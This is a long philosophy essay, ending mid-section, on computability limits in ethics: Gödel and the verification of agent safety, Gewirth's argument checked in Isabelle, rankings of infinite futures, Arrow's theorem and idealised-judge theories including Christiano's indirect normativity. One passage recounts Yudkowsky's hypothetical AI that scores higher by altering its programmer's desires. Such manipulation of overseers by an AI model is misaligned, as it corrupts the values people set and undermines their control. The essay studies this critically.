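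If a moral theory makes rightness depend on an arithmetical question that it cannot settle, it cannot settle what is right. Suppose that releasing an agent is right exactly when the agent will never do harm, and that one agent will do harm only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC. A theory whose verdicts are derived from the ZFC axioms gives no verdict on releasing this agent, provided those axioms prove nothing false about whether programs halt. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem in this way to argue that any framework adequate for reasoning about general AI leaves some safe systems without a proof of safety. A moral theory whose verdicts depend on such proofs must therefore give no verdict on some safe systems. The theory lacks a verdict in these cases because it cannot prove a fact about a program, although its moral principle specifies when release is right.

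Adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" supplies that fact. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a method of Turing's that repeats this step for each enlarged system. With well-chosen steps, every true statement that all whole numbers have some checkable property becomes provable at some step. However, no mechanical test can always identify the valid continuations. In Turing's construction, the proof of a statement relies on a continuation that is valid only if the statement is true, so the method doesn't help anyone who is unsure about the statement.

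### Attempts to prove that ethics is incomplete

Several writers have tried to draw further conclusions from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. An essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily raises the possibility of "true ethical propositions that no machine, no matter how advanced, can ever prove". But a machine can prove any single proposition by taking it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that some truths cannot be proved in any system as a common misunderstanding. To establish a limit on all machines, the essay would need to show that a whole class of moral questions is undecidable.

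Glendinning argues that a moral code can be complete or consistent but not both, so moral dilemmas are inescapable. He misstates Gödel's conditions, which he gives loosely as a code's power to justify itself and enough complexity to deal with the infinite possibilities of the real world. The valve theory covers infinitely many situations and still gives a verdict on each one.

He also counts ties as gaps. When Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay, utilitarianism does not oblige it to eat either one in particular. But the theory does imply that the ass may eat either, which is a reasonable verdict. Utilitarianism would have a gap here only if it left open whether eating the left bale was permissible.

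Baek (2018), in *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, defines a good action as an "arbitrary Turing machine" and a bad action as a specific machine that supposedly solves the halting problem. Baek concludes from Rice's theorem that a machine can decide that a bad action is bad but not that a good action is good. On this account, harm is predictable but benefit is not, which is supposed to explain why people have a reason not to create a miserable child but no reason to create a happy one.

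This argument fails because every Turing machine is a specific one. Mathematicians say "arbitrary" when they are talking about all machines at once. The moral conclusion also depends entirely on the definitions. If we swapped "good" and "bad" in them, the same reasoning would make benefit predictable and harm unpredictable, and people would have a reason to create happy children but none to avoid creating miserable ones.

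Lawyers have developed this debate the furthest. Brown and Greenberg, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Law*, argue that for any reasonably powerful formalisation of the law, one can construct a proposition it cannot resolve, and conclude that nobody can automate legal reasoning. Dow replied that legal and mathematical reasoning are fundamentally different. Garon, in *Fuller and Godel*, makes the narrower point that Gödel's result covers only formal systems, so it doesn't apply to law as it stands. Garon's objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to a statute that someone has written as a program. For such a statute, the better question is whether the unresolved proposition would ever come before a court.

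Courts also acquit a defendant when the prosecution doesn't prove its case. A moral theory could similarly treat any act it does not prove wrong as permissible, so that every act has a verdict. Gödel's theorem still holds, because in general no program can list all those verdicts. To report that an act is permissible, the program would have to establish that no proof of its wrongness will ever be found. Courts avoid this problem by setting a deadline for the prosecution to prove its case.

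Most gaps in moral theories are unrelated to this kind of logic. *Ethical Theory, Completeness & Consistency* (2007) argues that many leading theories are incomplete because they fail to account for both right and wrong, and that some are inconsistent because they allow an act to be both. A careful reader can find such faults and can often repair them by adding a principle.

### Right in every case

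Suppose one program can compute the theory's verdict on any case, and another can compute the right verdict. The claim that the theory is right in every case is then a Π1 claim. Checking a finite number of cases can refute it, if the theory gets even one wrong, but can't prove it.

No algorithm can decide, for every moral theory, whether all its verdicts are right, even when the right verdicts are trivial. Suppose that opening a certain valve is always wrong. For any program p, consider the theory that opening the valve is wrong except on day n, where n is the step at which p halts. Anyone can find the theory's verdict for day k by running p for k steps. The theory is right about every day exactly when p never halts, so an algorithm that could verify all such theories would solve the halting problem. Nobody would propose this theory, and a sensible one may have a short proof that it matches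 the truth.

If the theory is a list of axioms rather than a program, the claim that it gives the right verdict in every case is harder to verify. The claim then means that every case has a proof of the right verdict, which is a Π2 statement, like the claim that an agent eventually answers every question.

If, however, no program can work out the right verdicts, as with releasing an arbitrary agent, then any theory that amounts to a procedure is wrong in at least one case, and one can know this without examining any cases. But a principle that is not a procedure, such as "release an agent exactly when it will never do harm", can still be right. Assessing that principle requires arguing about whether harm is what matters, because checking agents one at a time will not settle it.

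In practice, people mostly test moral theories against their intuitions about particular cases. But any finite set of intuitions fits infinitely many theories that disagree about other cases. Pi similarly argues in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* that precedents can never determine a legal rule. One can prefer the simplest theory that fits, but logic alone gives no reason to think the moral truth is simple.

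Intuitions can be mistaken as well. If a judge is wrong about one case in twenty, a perfect theory will disagree with her in about 50 of 1,000 cases. An apparent counterexample therefore does not refute the theory, because she may be the one who is wrong. She might revise her intuition after reflection, but whether reflection leads to the right verdicts is disputed.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

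One way to avoid testing cases would be to derive the theory from premises that nobody can reject. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do this. He argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradiction, what he called the principle of generic consistency: every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, the argument is:

1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
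2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote out this argument for Isabelle, the proof checker that Singh used for Kant's test. They needed an unusually rich logic that could express conditional duties, several kinds of possibility, statements about all purposes at once, and the word "I". For this they borrowed an idea from the philosopher David Kaplan, who pointed out that some sentences, such as "I am here now", are true whenever anyone utters them, even though they could have been false. Gewirth's steps are supposed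 to be true in this way for any agent who thinks them through.

Nitpick, a program that searches for models, showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual and two possible worlds. The model needs two worlds because the axioms state that freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed. A failed search is poor evidence of a contradiction, since *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented source file, records that a different search program found no model for the axioms of the underlying logic, although Nitpick did find one.

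The argument is also valid. According to their paper *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. But to make it valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- Anyone who is an agent is one essentially.
- If something is good for an agent by definition, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.
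- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs cannot come about.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which uses the work as a case study, describes as minor the problems that the software revealed. The repairs to the proof are minor, but much of the moral argument depends on the added premises. Gewirth argues from what an agent values to what other people owe her, and the third premise is an important part of that argument. A chess player ought to save her queen if that is her best move, but it doesn't follow that saving it ought to be possible, or that her opponent ought not to trap it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that their premise is close to Gewirth's own wording, since he wrote that if I ought to do something, nobody ought to interfere with my capacity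 to do it. That makes the formalisation more faithful, but it doesn't answer the objection raised by the chess example.

The premise about interference is also odd because it works in both directions. If an avalanche makes someone's well-being impossible, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with it. Hardly anyone would accept this as an account of interference. The formal proof uses the two-way version to get from "my well-being ought to be possible" to "it ought to be that nobody interferes with it". Isabelle cannot detect this problem because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

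A model with one individual shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, but not that they stay consistent when someone adds the fact that two people need the same lifejacket, a problem like that of the borrower with two debts.

Most philosophers have not accepted the argument. Beyleveld, one of its main defenders, writes in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2011) that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". The formal proof shows that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of a short list of premises. András Kornai proposed in 2014 that an AI able to recognise itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself, but the proof shows this only for a machine that accepts every premise.

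## Rankings of infinite futures that no rule can state

A theory that permits releasing an agent exactly when it will never do harm has a clear principle, even if it can't settle every case. Some theories about the distant future have a deeper problem, because nobody can state a principle that does what they require. The problem mostly affects people who think, as Sidgwick did, that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. If the future never ends, two possible futures may both contain infinite welfare, so comparing their totals won't show which is better.

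### Two requirements

Economists represent an endless future as an infinite sequence of numbers, one for the welfare of each generation. They often look for a ranking of these sequences that meets two requirements:

- Anonymity: swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations makes no difference, so (3,5,0,0,…) is exactly as good as (5,3,0,0,…).
- The Pareto principle: raising some generation's welfare while lowering none makes a future better.

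Discounting breaks the anonymity requirement, since it makes (5,3,0,0,…) better than (3,5,0,0,…).

"Odd" is the future (1,0,1,0,…), in which the odd-numbered generations do well, and "Even" is (0,1,0,1,…), in which the even-numbered ones do. Odd is better for half the generations and worse for the other half, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank them. Swapping finitely many generations doesn't rank them either, because it changes nothing after a certain point, and each future is still better for half the generations beyond that point. So the two requirements don't determine whether Odd is better, Even is better or they tie.

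The fact that swapping each odd-numbered generation with the next one turns Odd into Even doesn't prove that the two are tied. This takes infinitely many swaps, and a rule that treated every infinite rearrangement of a future as equally good would contradict the Pareto principle. For example, let "Late Odd" be (0,0,1,0,1,0,…), which is Odd with the first generation's welfare lowered to 0. Odd is better by the Pareto principle, but the rule would rank them as equal, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s and so some rearrangement turns one into the other.

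A tie also conflicts with the plausible idea that adding the same generation to the start of two futures doesn't affect which is better. Adding a generation with welfare 0 to the start of each turns Odd into Even, and Even into Late Odd. If Odd and Even tied, Even and Late Odd would tie too, so Odd would tie with Late Odd, which is impossible.

### Svensson's proof and the axiom of choice

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some ranking meets both requirements and compares every pair of futures. The argument goes roughly like this:

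1. Start with the comparisons that the two requirements settle. One future beats another if, after rearranging finitely many of its generations, it is worse for no generation and better for at least one.
2. Take a pair that these comparisons leave unranked, such as Odd and Even, and choose which is better.
3. Add every comparison that now follows. If Odd beats Even and Even beats some third future, Odd beats that future too. This never produces a contradiction.
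4. Continue until no unranked pair is left.

With finitely many futures, a clerk could make these choices. But there are too many infinite sequences to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the requirements don't determine which way to choose. Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice to show that a complete set of choices exists. The axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each set.

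Bertrand Russell illustrated the axiom of choice with a man who has infinitely many pairs of boots and infinitely many pairs of socks. "Take the left boot" is a rule that picks one boot from each pair. If the socks in each pair are exactly alike, no rule picks one sock from each pair, but the axiom implies that a selection of one from each exists anyway. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, which is part of ZFC (the C stands for "choice").

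### Why nobody can describe the ranking

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that Svensson could not have avoided the axiom. The central step is to show that any complete ranking of this kind produces a "non-measurable" set, one with no well-defined probability. The proof is easiest to follow when welfare is always 0 or 1:

1. Toss a coin for each generation, with heads for welfare 1 and tails for 0. Produce two futures, A and B, in this way. Suppose that "A is better than B" has a definite probability.
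2. Rearranging finitely many generations in A or in B doesn't affect which is better. By a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, the probability must then be 0 or 1.
3. "B is better than A" has the same probability, because the coins treat A and B alike. Both can't have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and A and B tie with probability 1.
4. It follows that some particular future F ties with a randomly produced future with probability 1.
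5. Now reverse the first generation's coin in A. The result is also a random future, so it ties with F with probability 1 as well. A and the altered version of A must then almost always tie with each other. But they differ only in one generation's welfare, so one of them is always better, which is a contradiction.

Anyone who used such a ranking would therefore be unable to say how likely one random future was to be better than another.

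The result also shows that the ranking's existence depends on the axiom of choice. Zame points out that nearly all of economics and classical analysis needs only a weaker axiom, "dependent choice", which allows an endless series of choices, each depending on the one before. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that this weaker axiom is compatible with every set of real numbers being measurable. If every such set is measurable, no complete ranking exists. So if we replace the axiom of choice with dependent choice, the resulting axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that a complete ranking exists.

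Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of futures must be tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, disprove this by slightly changing Svensson's method to produce a ranking with almost no ties. They confirm that the other theorems are correct.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Lauwers considered only welfare levels of 0 and 1, and the only changes a ranking had to count as improvements were those where infinitely many generations gain and none lose. The proof uses infinite sets of whole numbers to divide the generations into blocks. The set {1, 4, 6, 10, …}, for instance, produces the blocks 1–3, 4–5, 6–9 and so on. For each set, the proof compares a future where only alternate blocks do well, starting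 with the first, with one where only the other blocks do. For the set of all whole numbers, these futures are Odd and Even.

Whether a complete ranking places the earlier-starting or the later-starting future higher, removing suitable numbers from the set reverses the result. Suppose Even beats Odd, so the future that starts later wins. Removing the number 1 leaves {2, 3, 4, …}, for which the two futures are Even and Late Odd. Even also beats Late Odd, since Late Odd is no better than Odd, but now Even is the future that starts earlier. A property is called non-Ramsey if removing numbers can always reverse it in this way, and Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that proving such a property exists requires more than dependent choice.

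Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) proved in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* that proving the rankings exist requires more of the axiom of choice than proving that non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets exist.

### What "explicitly described" means

Zame and Lauwers both conclude that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking, but they mean different things by this. For Lauwers, an object has no explicit description if proving that it exists requires the axiom of choice. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared such a proof to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is. Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure.

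In Zame's more precise definition, a ranking is definable if some formula in the language of set theory picks out exactly the pairs in which the first future is at least as good as the second. Zame's theorem is that no definable ranking can be proved from the ZFC axioms to be complete and meet the requirements. Some formula may still define such a ranking. One does if every set is "constructible", in a sense Gödel introduced in the 1930s, because Svensson's choices can then be made in a definable order. But if the ZFC axioms are consistent, it can't be proved from them that every set is constructible.

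This limit is stronger than uncomputability. No algorithm decides which programs halt, but the phrase "programs that halt" still defines them. No one can define a complete utilitarian ranking of infinite futures and prove from the usual axioms that the definition works.

The limit depends on counting every infinite sequence as a possible future. If we consider only futures that some program can print, generation by generation, we can number the programs and go through the pairs of futures in order. Whenever a pair is unranked, we favour the future whose program comes earlier in the list. This defines a complete ranking without the axiom of choice, although the order of the list has no moral significance.

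No algorithm can apply this ranking, or any other that meets the two requirements. For any program p, there is a future in which generation n has welfare 1 if p halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. This future is better than one where welfare is always 0 if p halts, and identical to it if p doesn't. An algorithm that applied the ranking could therefore decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. For futures that programs can print, then, a complete ranking can be stated but not computed.

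### Asking for less

One way out is to weaken the Pareto principle. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a future to be better only if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. If welfare levels are the positive whole numbers, they can describe a complete ranking:

1. Count the generations at level 1, the lowest. The future with fewer of them is better.
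2. If both futures have the same finite number, compare level 2 in the same way, and so on.
3. If both have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they tie.

Under this rule, some enormous improvements do not raise a future's rank. A future in which every second generation lives at level 1 ties with one in which only every millionth does. The method also fails if the welfare scale contains a series that is endless in both directions, like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and every complete ranking then needs the axiom of choice again. This rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1, because the fractions …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … form such a series.

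*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) uses a slightly more demanding principle, which counts a change as an improvement if nobody loses and the share of generations that gain approaches 100%. This further limits explicit complete rankings, which then exist only if there are finitely many welfare levels.

The other option is to leave some pairs unranked. Marcus Pivato and Marc Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) covers several such criteria, including the overtaking rule. For whole-number welfare levels, one future overtakes another if its running total is higher from some generation onwards. For example, (0,2,2,2,…) has running totals 0, 2, 4, 6, …, while (1,1,1,1,…) has 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The first future's total is higher from the third generation onwards, so the rule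 ranks it as better. The rule meets both requirements but doesn't rank Odd and Even, whose running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, …. Odd's total is never lower, but the two are equal at every even-numbered generation.

Lauwers explains how to fill such gaps. The method starts with a family of sets of generations that count as "large". A set is large exactly when its complement is not, the overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is large. One future is then at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at every generation in some large set. Odd and Even tie if the even numbers form a large set, and otherwise Odd is better. But someone has to decide whether each set of generations, including the even numbers, is large. As before, proving that a suitable family exists requires part of the axiom of choice.

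The overtaking rule itself is easy to state, but applying it is harder than the halting problem, even when programs print both futures. "X overtakes Y" means that there is a generation N such that, for every n from N onwards, X's running total is ahead at n. A program can compare two totals of whole numbers, so this is a Σ2 claim. It is also as hard as any Σ2 problem:

1. Take any agent whose program runs indefinitely, and suppose we can tell at each step whether it does harm.
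2. Give X's first generation welfare 1 and Y's first generation 0, so X leads by 1.
3. For each step at which the agent does no harm, add two generations with welfare 0 to both futures.
4. For each step at which it does harm, add a generation with welfare 1 in Y and 0 in X, so Y draws level. Then add one with 1 in X and 0 in Y, which restores the lead.
5. X stays ahead from some point onwards exactly when the agent does harm only finitely often, and deciding that is as hard as any Σ2 problem.

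So watching the totals can neither confirm nor refute that X is better.

### Infinite societies and Arrow's dictator

Computability causes a related difficulty for voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three options into a ranking for society. He required that society prefer X to Y whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of X and Y depend only on how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, every rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences society always shares. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, a rule can meet the conditions without having a dictator.

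In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, Mihara (1997) proved that there must again be a dictator if the rule has to be computable. A few people can count as infinitely many voters. For example, a drug regulator might ask a few experts how to restrict a new medicine, and each answer might depend on which of infinitely many possible situations turns out to be real. Mihara treats each expert in each situation as a separate voter.

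Call a group decisive if society shares its preference whenever its members all agree. When there is no dictator, the decisive groups behave like Lauwers's large sets. In particular, a group that includes all but finitely many voters is always decisive. The proof uses this fact:

1. Number the voters and take any program p. Let voter n prefer X to Y if p halts within n steps, and Y to X otherwise. A short program can work out any voter's preference.
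2. If p halts, all but finitely many voters prefer X, so society prefers X.
3. If p never halts, every voter prefers Y, so society prefers Y.
4. An algorithm that worked out society's preference from descriptions like this would solve the halting problem.

If voter 7 is a dictator, this difficulty does not arise, because one only needs to run p for seven steps. But in the drug regulator's case, having a dictator means that one expert's opinion about one possible situation overrides all other opinions about every situation.

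A fair rule can be stated explicitly despite Mihara's theorem. *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* (Mihara 1999) describes a rule that has no dictator and considers only groups whose membership a program can decide. The rule goes through a list of these groups and counts each one as decisive if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to every group already counted. No ordinary algorithm can carry out this rule.

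### The finite reply

Someone who thinks ethics only has to deal with finite cases can reply that there will be a last generation. Adding up welfare then ranks every pair of futures and meets both requirements, and a program can compute the sum if welfare levels are whole numbers. This holds whether the last generation lives in a thousand years or a trillion, but choosing between acts can still be uncomputable if nobody can put an upper bound on how long the future might last.

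This is a good reply if we know that the future is finite, but we don't. Nobody could observe an endless future as a whole, but that isn't evidence that the future will end. A utilitarian who gives an endless future even a small probability still needs a way to compare endless futures.

A more modest reply seems stronger to me than denying that the future could be endless: many choices don't need a complete ranking.

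If two acts lead to futures that are the same after some generation, we can rank the acts by adding up the differences until then, and the overtaking rule gives the same answer. Two futures can be unranked only if the differences between them never end. A theory can still count an act as permissible whenever no available alternative is better, which would allow someone who had to choose between Odd and Even to choose either.

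## What an ideal moral judge could settle

Someone who has given up on finding a rule for comparing Odd and Even might say that the better future is the one a perfectly informed and impartial judge would prefer. Many theories define right verdicts this way, for everyday acts as well as infinite futures. Such a theory doesn't need a procedure for reaching verdicts, but it does need a description of the imaginary judge. The questions she can settle depend on what that description grants her, which can be anything from a little more time to knowledge of every mathematical truth.

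### What different theories grant the judge

The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known account of an ideal moral judge in 1952. On his view, an act is right if an "ideal observer" would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

Firth's examples of non-ethical facts would naturally include who gets hurt and how badly, but whether a program halts is also a non-ethical fact, as is every other truth of arithmetic. If Firth's description is taken literally, the observer could look at the villain's switch software and know whether to release her. The observer could also answer questions at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which is far more than a halting oracle could do. Even so, two observers who fit the description might disagree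 about Odd and Even, because knowing everyone's welfare doesn't determine which future is better.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses. It surveys a new situation, works out the consequences of each possible act, and chooses by giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected. Hare didn't specify how far its powers of thought exceed ours. If the archangel calculates a trillion times faster than a person, but each step still takes some fixed time, it can compute only what a Turing machine can. That is more than enough for the water engineer's table. In the railway case, the archangel would also need to know already what the software will do.

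Full-information accounts usually identify what is good for a person with what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and lists Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Hare among those who developed or endorsed it. Some related accounts require less than full information. Sidgwick wanted "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that she imagine her options accurately.

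These differences are large if one of her options is to start a program. A perfect forecast includes whether the program ever halts. She doesn't need to know this to meet Williams's requirement, since she can avoid a false belief by having no belief about it. She doesn't need to know it to meet Lewis's either, because someone could imagine a halt and an endless run perfectly and still not know which will happen.

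A theory could also grant the judge knowledge of every logical consequence of what she knows. If she knows some modest, true axioms of arithmetic, she can then determine whether any given program halts, just as a halting oracle can. Whenever a program halts, the axioms prove that it does. So if "this program halts" is not among the consequences, she can conclude that it never will.

### Right as the answer to a fixed question

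The philosopher Toby Ord summarised the metaethics of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as the view that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) rejected this summary, using two calculators to explain why. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator is designed to calculate 2 + 3, and the second is designed to calculate what it will itself display. The first is correct only if it displays 5, whereas the second is correct whatever it displays.

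Yudkowsky worried about an AI that resembles the second calculator. Suppose its programmers try to make it do what they want, and it ends up giving 20 points to a world with 20 units of something a programmer weakly wants, and 60 points to a world with 30 units of something he strongly wants. If the first thing is hard to get, the AI can score more by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms.

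On Yudkowsky's own view, "right" refers to a fixed question that includes "What will save my people?", "How can we all have more fun?" and perhaps a thousand others like them. People are asking this question even though they can't write all of it down, much as a calculator can't inspect its own circuits. Moral arguments can change people's values, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but these changes always start from that question.

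Despite the essay's title, a question such as "Which programs halt?" can be fixed without being computable. The second calculator's question is always easy, because a machine that displays 7 whatever anyone presses answers it correctly. A theory that made a judge's verdicts right merely because she reached them would avoid undecidability in the same way, by making mistakes impossible. To keep mistakes possible, ideal-judge theories have to restrict the conditions under which her verdicts count.

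Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had earlier described conditions of this kind for a whole population. In this proposal, a powerful AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. Thinking faster doesn't make anything new computable, but knowing more might, depending on which facts people learn.

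### Christiano's construction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most exact description of an ideal judge in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a process that would find the right values, rather than specifying the values themselves. Christiano presented his version as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

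The construction goes roughly like this:

1. Collect detailed data on one person's brain. Define H as the mathematical model of her that a brute-force search finds to explain the data.
2. Define T as an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine would do, or a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
3. Define what happens when H uses T. H types something, T runs it and returns the result, H responds, and so on.
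4. H can use T to make herself a pleasant place to live, and to create colleagues by copying herself or simulating other people. Together they can spend as long as they like working out what is good.
5. At the end, they output a single number, U. They can use T to work out what an AI in the real world does, and make U higher the better they think it is.
6. Build an AI whose goal is to make U as high as possible.

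Steps 3 to 5 only define U. Nobody runs them, and the AI has to reason about what U would be. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares this with defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but extremely hard to calculate. Leake and Persson later wrote out the mathematics of another proposal in the same family in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

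Christiano hoped that an AI could form sensible beliefs about U without calculating it. People can tell that H would probably object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as they do should be able to tell too. A commenter on his post *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012) offered a counterexample. Suppose the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A brute-force search would still recover it in principle, so U would be the same. People would still expect U to penalise torture, but an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't derive this from the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's own understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that asking would help, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The problem with the hash is the amount of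 computation needed to break it, which would remain even if every step were computable.

The halting problem arises at step 3. H might accidentally start an endless loop, and then she would never get a reply and U would have no value. Christiano suggested a safety net that would stop, say, anything that ran for more than a million years. But he also wanted H to be able to run programs for any length of time, which rules out a fixed limit on all of them. He accepted that no safety net could be complete.

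Another suggestion in the discussion was to give T a halting oracle, so that H could check whether each program halts before running it. This would work for ordinary programs, but the oracle can't decide in general whether programs that consult it will halt, so H would still need to be careful with those.

### Reflection that never ends

H has to finish and output a number. Real moral reflection has no obvious end, but a person's view might eventually stop changing. A theory could define the right verdict as the one she would settle on permanently, even if she never knew she had settled.

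Being able to revise her verdict greatly extends what the judge can get right. If she can recognise harm when it occurs, she can judge whether a program is harmless by starting with the verdict "harmless", running the program one step at a time forever, and switching to "harmful" if it does any harm. For every program, she ends up with the correct verdict after changing her mind at most once. No algorithm can do this for every program if it must also signal when its verdict is final.

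E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both published studies of this kind of procedure in 1965. A problem is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses for each input, and the guesses eventually stay at the right answer. Joseph Shoenfield had proved in 1959 that these are exactly the problems a program could solve with a halting oracle, a result known as the limit lemma.

To see that an oracle can do whatever endless revision can, take a judge whose reflection follows a program and who eventually settles on every question:

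1. Look at her verdict on some question at stage s, starting with s = 0.
2. Write a program that continues her reflection from stage s and halts if her verdict ever changes.
3. Ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it doesn't, her verdict at stage s is final.
4. If it does, move on to the next stage. She settles eventually, so this search comes to an end.

The other half of the proof replaces the oracle with guesses:

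1. Take any program that reaches verdicts with the help of a halting oracle.
2. At stage s, run it for s steps without the oracle. Whenever it asks whether some program halts, answer "yes" if that program halts within s steps and "no" otherwise. If there is no verdict after s steps, guess "no".
3. With the real oracle, the program asks only finitely many questions before it reaches its verdict. Any program it asks about that does halt will do so at some definite step, so from some stage onwards every answer is correct.
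4. Once s is also large enough for the run to finish, the guess is the true verdict and never changes again.

A judge with unlimited time and no special knowledge can settle the same questions as a judge who knows every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic, as long as nobody needs to know when the first judge has reached her final answer.

| What the theory grants the judge | Which decision problems she can settle |
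|---|---|
| As much time as she needs, but she must announce her final verdict | Decidable problems |
| Endless time, and the verdict she eventually keeps is the one that counts | Problems a halting oracle would make decidable |
| Every logical consequence of modest axioms of arithmetic | Problems a halting oracle would make decidable |
| Every truth of arithmetic | Problems at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy |

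The first two rows assume that a program could simulate her reflection. If she can do something that no program can, the table may understate what she could settle.

The drawback is that when the judge's endless revision solves a problem that no algorithm can, no program can calculate, for each question, a date by which she will have settled. If a program could, one could simulate her up to that date and read off the verdict, so an algorithm would solve the problem after all. Someone who has to decide today whether to release an agent can use only her provisional verdict, which might mean only that the agent has been harmless so far.

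*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's approach replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", which nobody has useful intuitions about. Defining the verdict as a limit removes the need to choose a number of years, but it doesn't help anyone obtain the verdict.

### Whether she ever settles

The limit lemma covers judges who eventually settle on a verdict, but some might not. Suppose a judge is deciding whether someone may break a promise, and each new consideration she finds outweighs all the earlier ones and reverses her verdict. If she goes through the whole numbers in order and finds a consideration at every even prime, she changes her mind only once, at 2. If she finds one at every prime, she keeps changing her mind forever, because there are infinitely many primes.

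The ideal judge settles on a question if, after some stage, her verdict never changes. The claim that she settles is a Σ2 claim. Deciding it is also as hard as any Σ2 problem, because for any agent whose harmful steps a program can recognise, we can have the judge find a new consideration that changes her verdict each time the agent does harm. She then settles exactly when the agent does harm only finitely many times.

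As with the agent, neither watching such a judge nor consulting a halting oracle would always reveal whether she settles on an answer. By the limit lemma, even a second judge who reflected on this question forever would, for some judges, settle on the wrong answer or never settle at all.

An ideal-judge theory gives a verdict in every case only if the judge settles on every question. That claim has the form "for every question, there is a stage such that, at every later stage, her verdict is the same", which makes it Π3, one level above the Σ2 claim that she settles on a single question. Deciding whether it is true can be as hard as any Π3 problem. Every Π3 claim says that all the claims on some infinite list of Σ2 claims are true, and one can design a judge who settles on question n exactly when the nth claim on the list is true. So finding out whether an ideal-judge theory is complete can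 be harder than finding out what the judge would conclude about any question on which she settles.

These results are about all possible judges, and a particular one may be easy to predict. A judge who allows herself at most ten changes of mind on each question will settle, although she can't be sure that her verdict is final until she has used all ten. Finite memory also makes the problem decidable. If a judge has finitely many states, receives no new information and makes no random choices, she must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle from then on. Simulating her until a state recurs shows whether her verdict changes within the cycle.

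An actual person's brain is more like this finite judge. The trouble arises when a theorist gives her unlimited memory to improve her judgement. The theorist could instead give her a very large but fixed memory, but would then have to defend its size.

### Whether full information is possible

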